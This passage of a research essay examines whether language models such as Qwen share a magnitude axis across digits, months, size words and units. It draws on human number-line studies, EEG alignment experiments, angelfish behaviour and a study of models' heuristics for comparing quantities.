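Links are common between digits and months but probably much rarer between digits and size words. If these links encourage sharing, digits should have more in common with months than with size words. The opposite should hold if using the same weights to answer "which is larger?" matters more.

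Networks may not always need explicit training on how two formats correspond to compare quantities across them. In *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, a network could partly compare numerals with non-symbolic quantities before any training that mapped one format to the other. This evidence is limited because the network did so mainly for pairs that included the numeral 1.

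One could test these arguments directly by training Singh's Transformer on two orders and varying whether both use the same comparison question, whether their items appear together, and whether the training data includes links. The cosine between the two axes would show which of these matters. The network had about 50,000 parameters and ran on a laptop, so the experiment would need little compute.

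### The comparison with human cognition

A single axis for order would resemble the mental number line. People compare two numbers faster when they are further apart, which is called the distance effect, and they compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. Hu and colleagues describe these effects as signs of a line on which larger numbers are closer together. They also describe the triple-code model, in which people have separate codes for written digits, number words and approximate quantity, and translate between them as needed. Under that model, people can have a general sense of number without using the same code for "3" and "three".

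Some theories extend the number line to other quantities. Luyckx and colleagues cite Walsh (2003) among the work suggesting that magnitude signals in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, link space, time and number. A shared magnitude system would cover digits and size words, but not obviously months, since March comes after February without being larger. A position code would cover months more naturally than size words, because size words have no fixed places.

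This makes Singh's comparison of digits and size words more interesting than the two comparisons with months. If Qwen had a common magnitude axis, the directions for digits and size words should be similar. Their low cosine is some evidence against a common axis, subject to the earlier doubts about the digit probe.

#### Aligned codes in people and networks

Luyckx and colleagues looked for a common code for numbers and payouts by recording electrical signals from the scalps of 46 people. Participants saw digits from 1 to 6 in two colours and judged which colour had the higher or lower average. They also learned the payouts of six coloured donkeys. From about 350 to 600 milliseconds after an item appeared, the signal pattern for each donkey resembled the pattern for the digit of the same rank. Most of the results from this period remained when the researchers removed any one digit and its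 matching donkey.

This shared code had more than one dimension. When Luyckx and colleagues reduced the recordings to one dimension, the match between digits and donkeys became much weaker, but three dimensions preserved it about as well as the full data. The second dimension roughly separated the highest and lowest items from those in the middle, and may have reflected how certain people were. The result therefore fits a shared subspace better than a single shared axis.

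They also simulated how such a code might develop. A small network learned one set of items and then a second. The two sets had separate inputs but shared a hidden layer and output weights. The network learned the second set faster when both sets had the same similarity structure. The hidden patterns for the two sets aligned only if the network kept the output weights from the first set, which fits the argument that reusing a readout encourages a shared code.

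In later experiments, published in 2021, people and recurrent neural networks (which carry information forward from one input to the next) did a comparison task with different scales in different contexts. Both developed parallel number lines, one for each context, aligned so that "more" and "less" generalised between them. The task rewarded this kind of generalisation, so we can't infer whether ordinary text prediction would also produce parallel lines.

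Animal behaviour also provides evidence. Miletto Petrazzini and Brennan (2020), in *Application of an abstract concept across magnitude dimensions by fish*, trained angelfish to choose either the shorter of two lines or the group with fewer items. The fish then applied the same rule to the other kind of display without further training.

None of this shows that all magnitudes share one axis. The fish could have used the same mechanism to compare two separate codes. Luyckx and colleagues acknowledge that scalp recordings lack the spatial resolution to show how many dimensions the shared code has. Their participants already knew numbers and might have silently ranked the donkeys, which would be a simpler explanation for the similar patterns. Brain imaging has a related problem, because two formats can activate the same area through different codes or because the tasks make similar demands.

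The human evidence is most useful as a source of predictions. It gives us reason to look for shared magnitude codes in language models and to look beyond a single dimension, but Qwen might represent magnitude quite differently.

### Comparing quantities with units

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m tests more directly for a general mechanism in language models. A model could convert both lengths to a common scale and compare them. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. They found signs that models often use a rougher method.

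The models did well when one quantity was much larger, but made many more errors when the quantities were nearly equal. In those cases, the quantity with the larger number often has the smaller unit, as with 110 centimetres and 1.2 metres.

Sasaki and colleagues then predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer, using different sets of cues. These are the R² values for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, where "nearly equal" means within a factor of about 1.6:

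| Cues | All comparisons | Nearly equal quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| How much the numerals and units differ | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| The true difference alone | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The differences are on a logarithmic scale. The yes-or-no cues in the first row did far better than the common scale, especially for nearly equal quantities, but the continuous differences in the second row barely beat the common scale. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the use of coarse cues than for separate number and unit mechanisms.

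The interventions better support that separation. Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to replace the parts of an activation that carried the numeral difference and the unit difference with parts from other questions. At every layer they reported in Qwen3-4B-Base, this produced the predicted answer more often than replacing the two common-scale quantities did. The common-scale interventions also did better than chance, so the model seems to have some information on a common scale but not to rely on it alone.

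Cacioli reports another apparent failure to share a scale, in which models' activations were less similar for equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", than for different quantities in the same unit. However, this could happen even if all the units shared an axis, because the activations might also strongly encode which unit was used. In the parallel-lines example, "1" is at a distance of 4 from "January" but only 2 from "3", even though digits and months move along the same axis as rank increases. Comparing each unit's direction from a short time to a long one would avoid this problem.

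The results from Sasaki and colleagues suggest that exact conversion is not the whole explanation, but they don't rule out a general mechanism. The pattern was similar for length and mass, which could mean that the model uses one mechanism to combine rough cues in both or that it learned the same shortcut twice. One could distinguish these possibilities by swapping the contents of the subspaces found for length in questions about mass. If this worked for the numeral subspace but not the unit subspace, the model would be using a general mechanism to compare numbers while handling units separately. The same kind of test could show whether "Which is larger, 3 or 7?" and "Which is larger, tiny or huge?" use a common mechanism, even if their probe directions are orthogonal.
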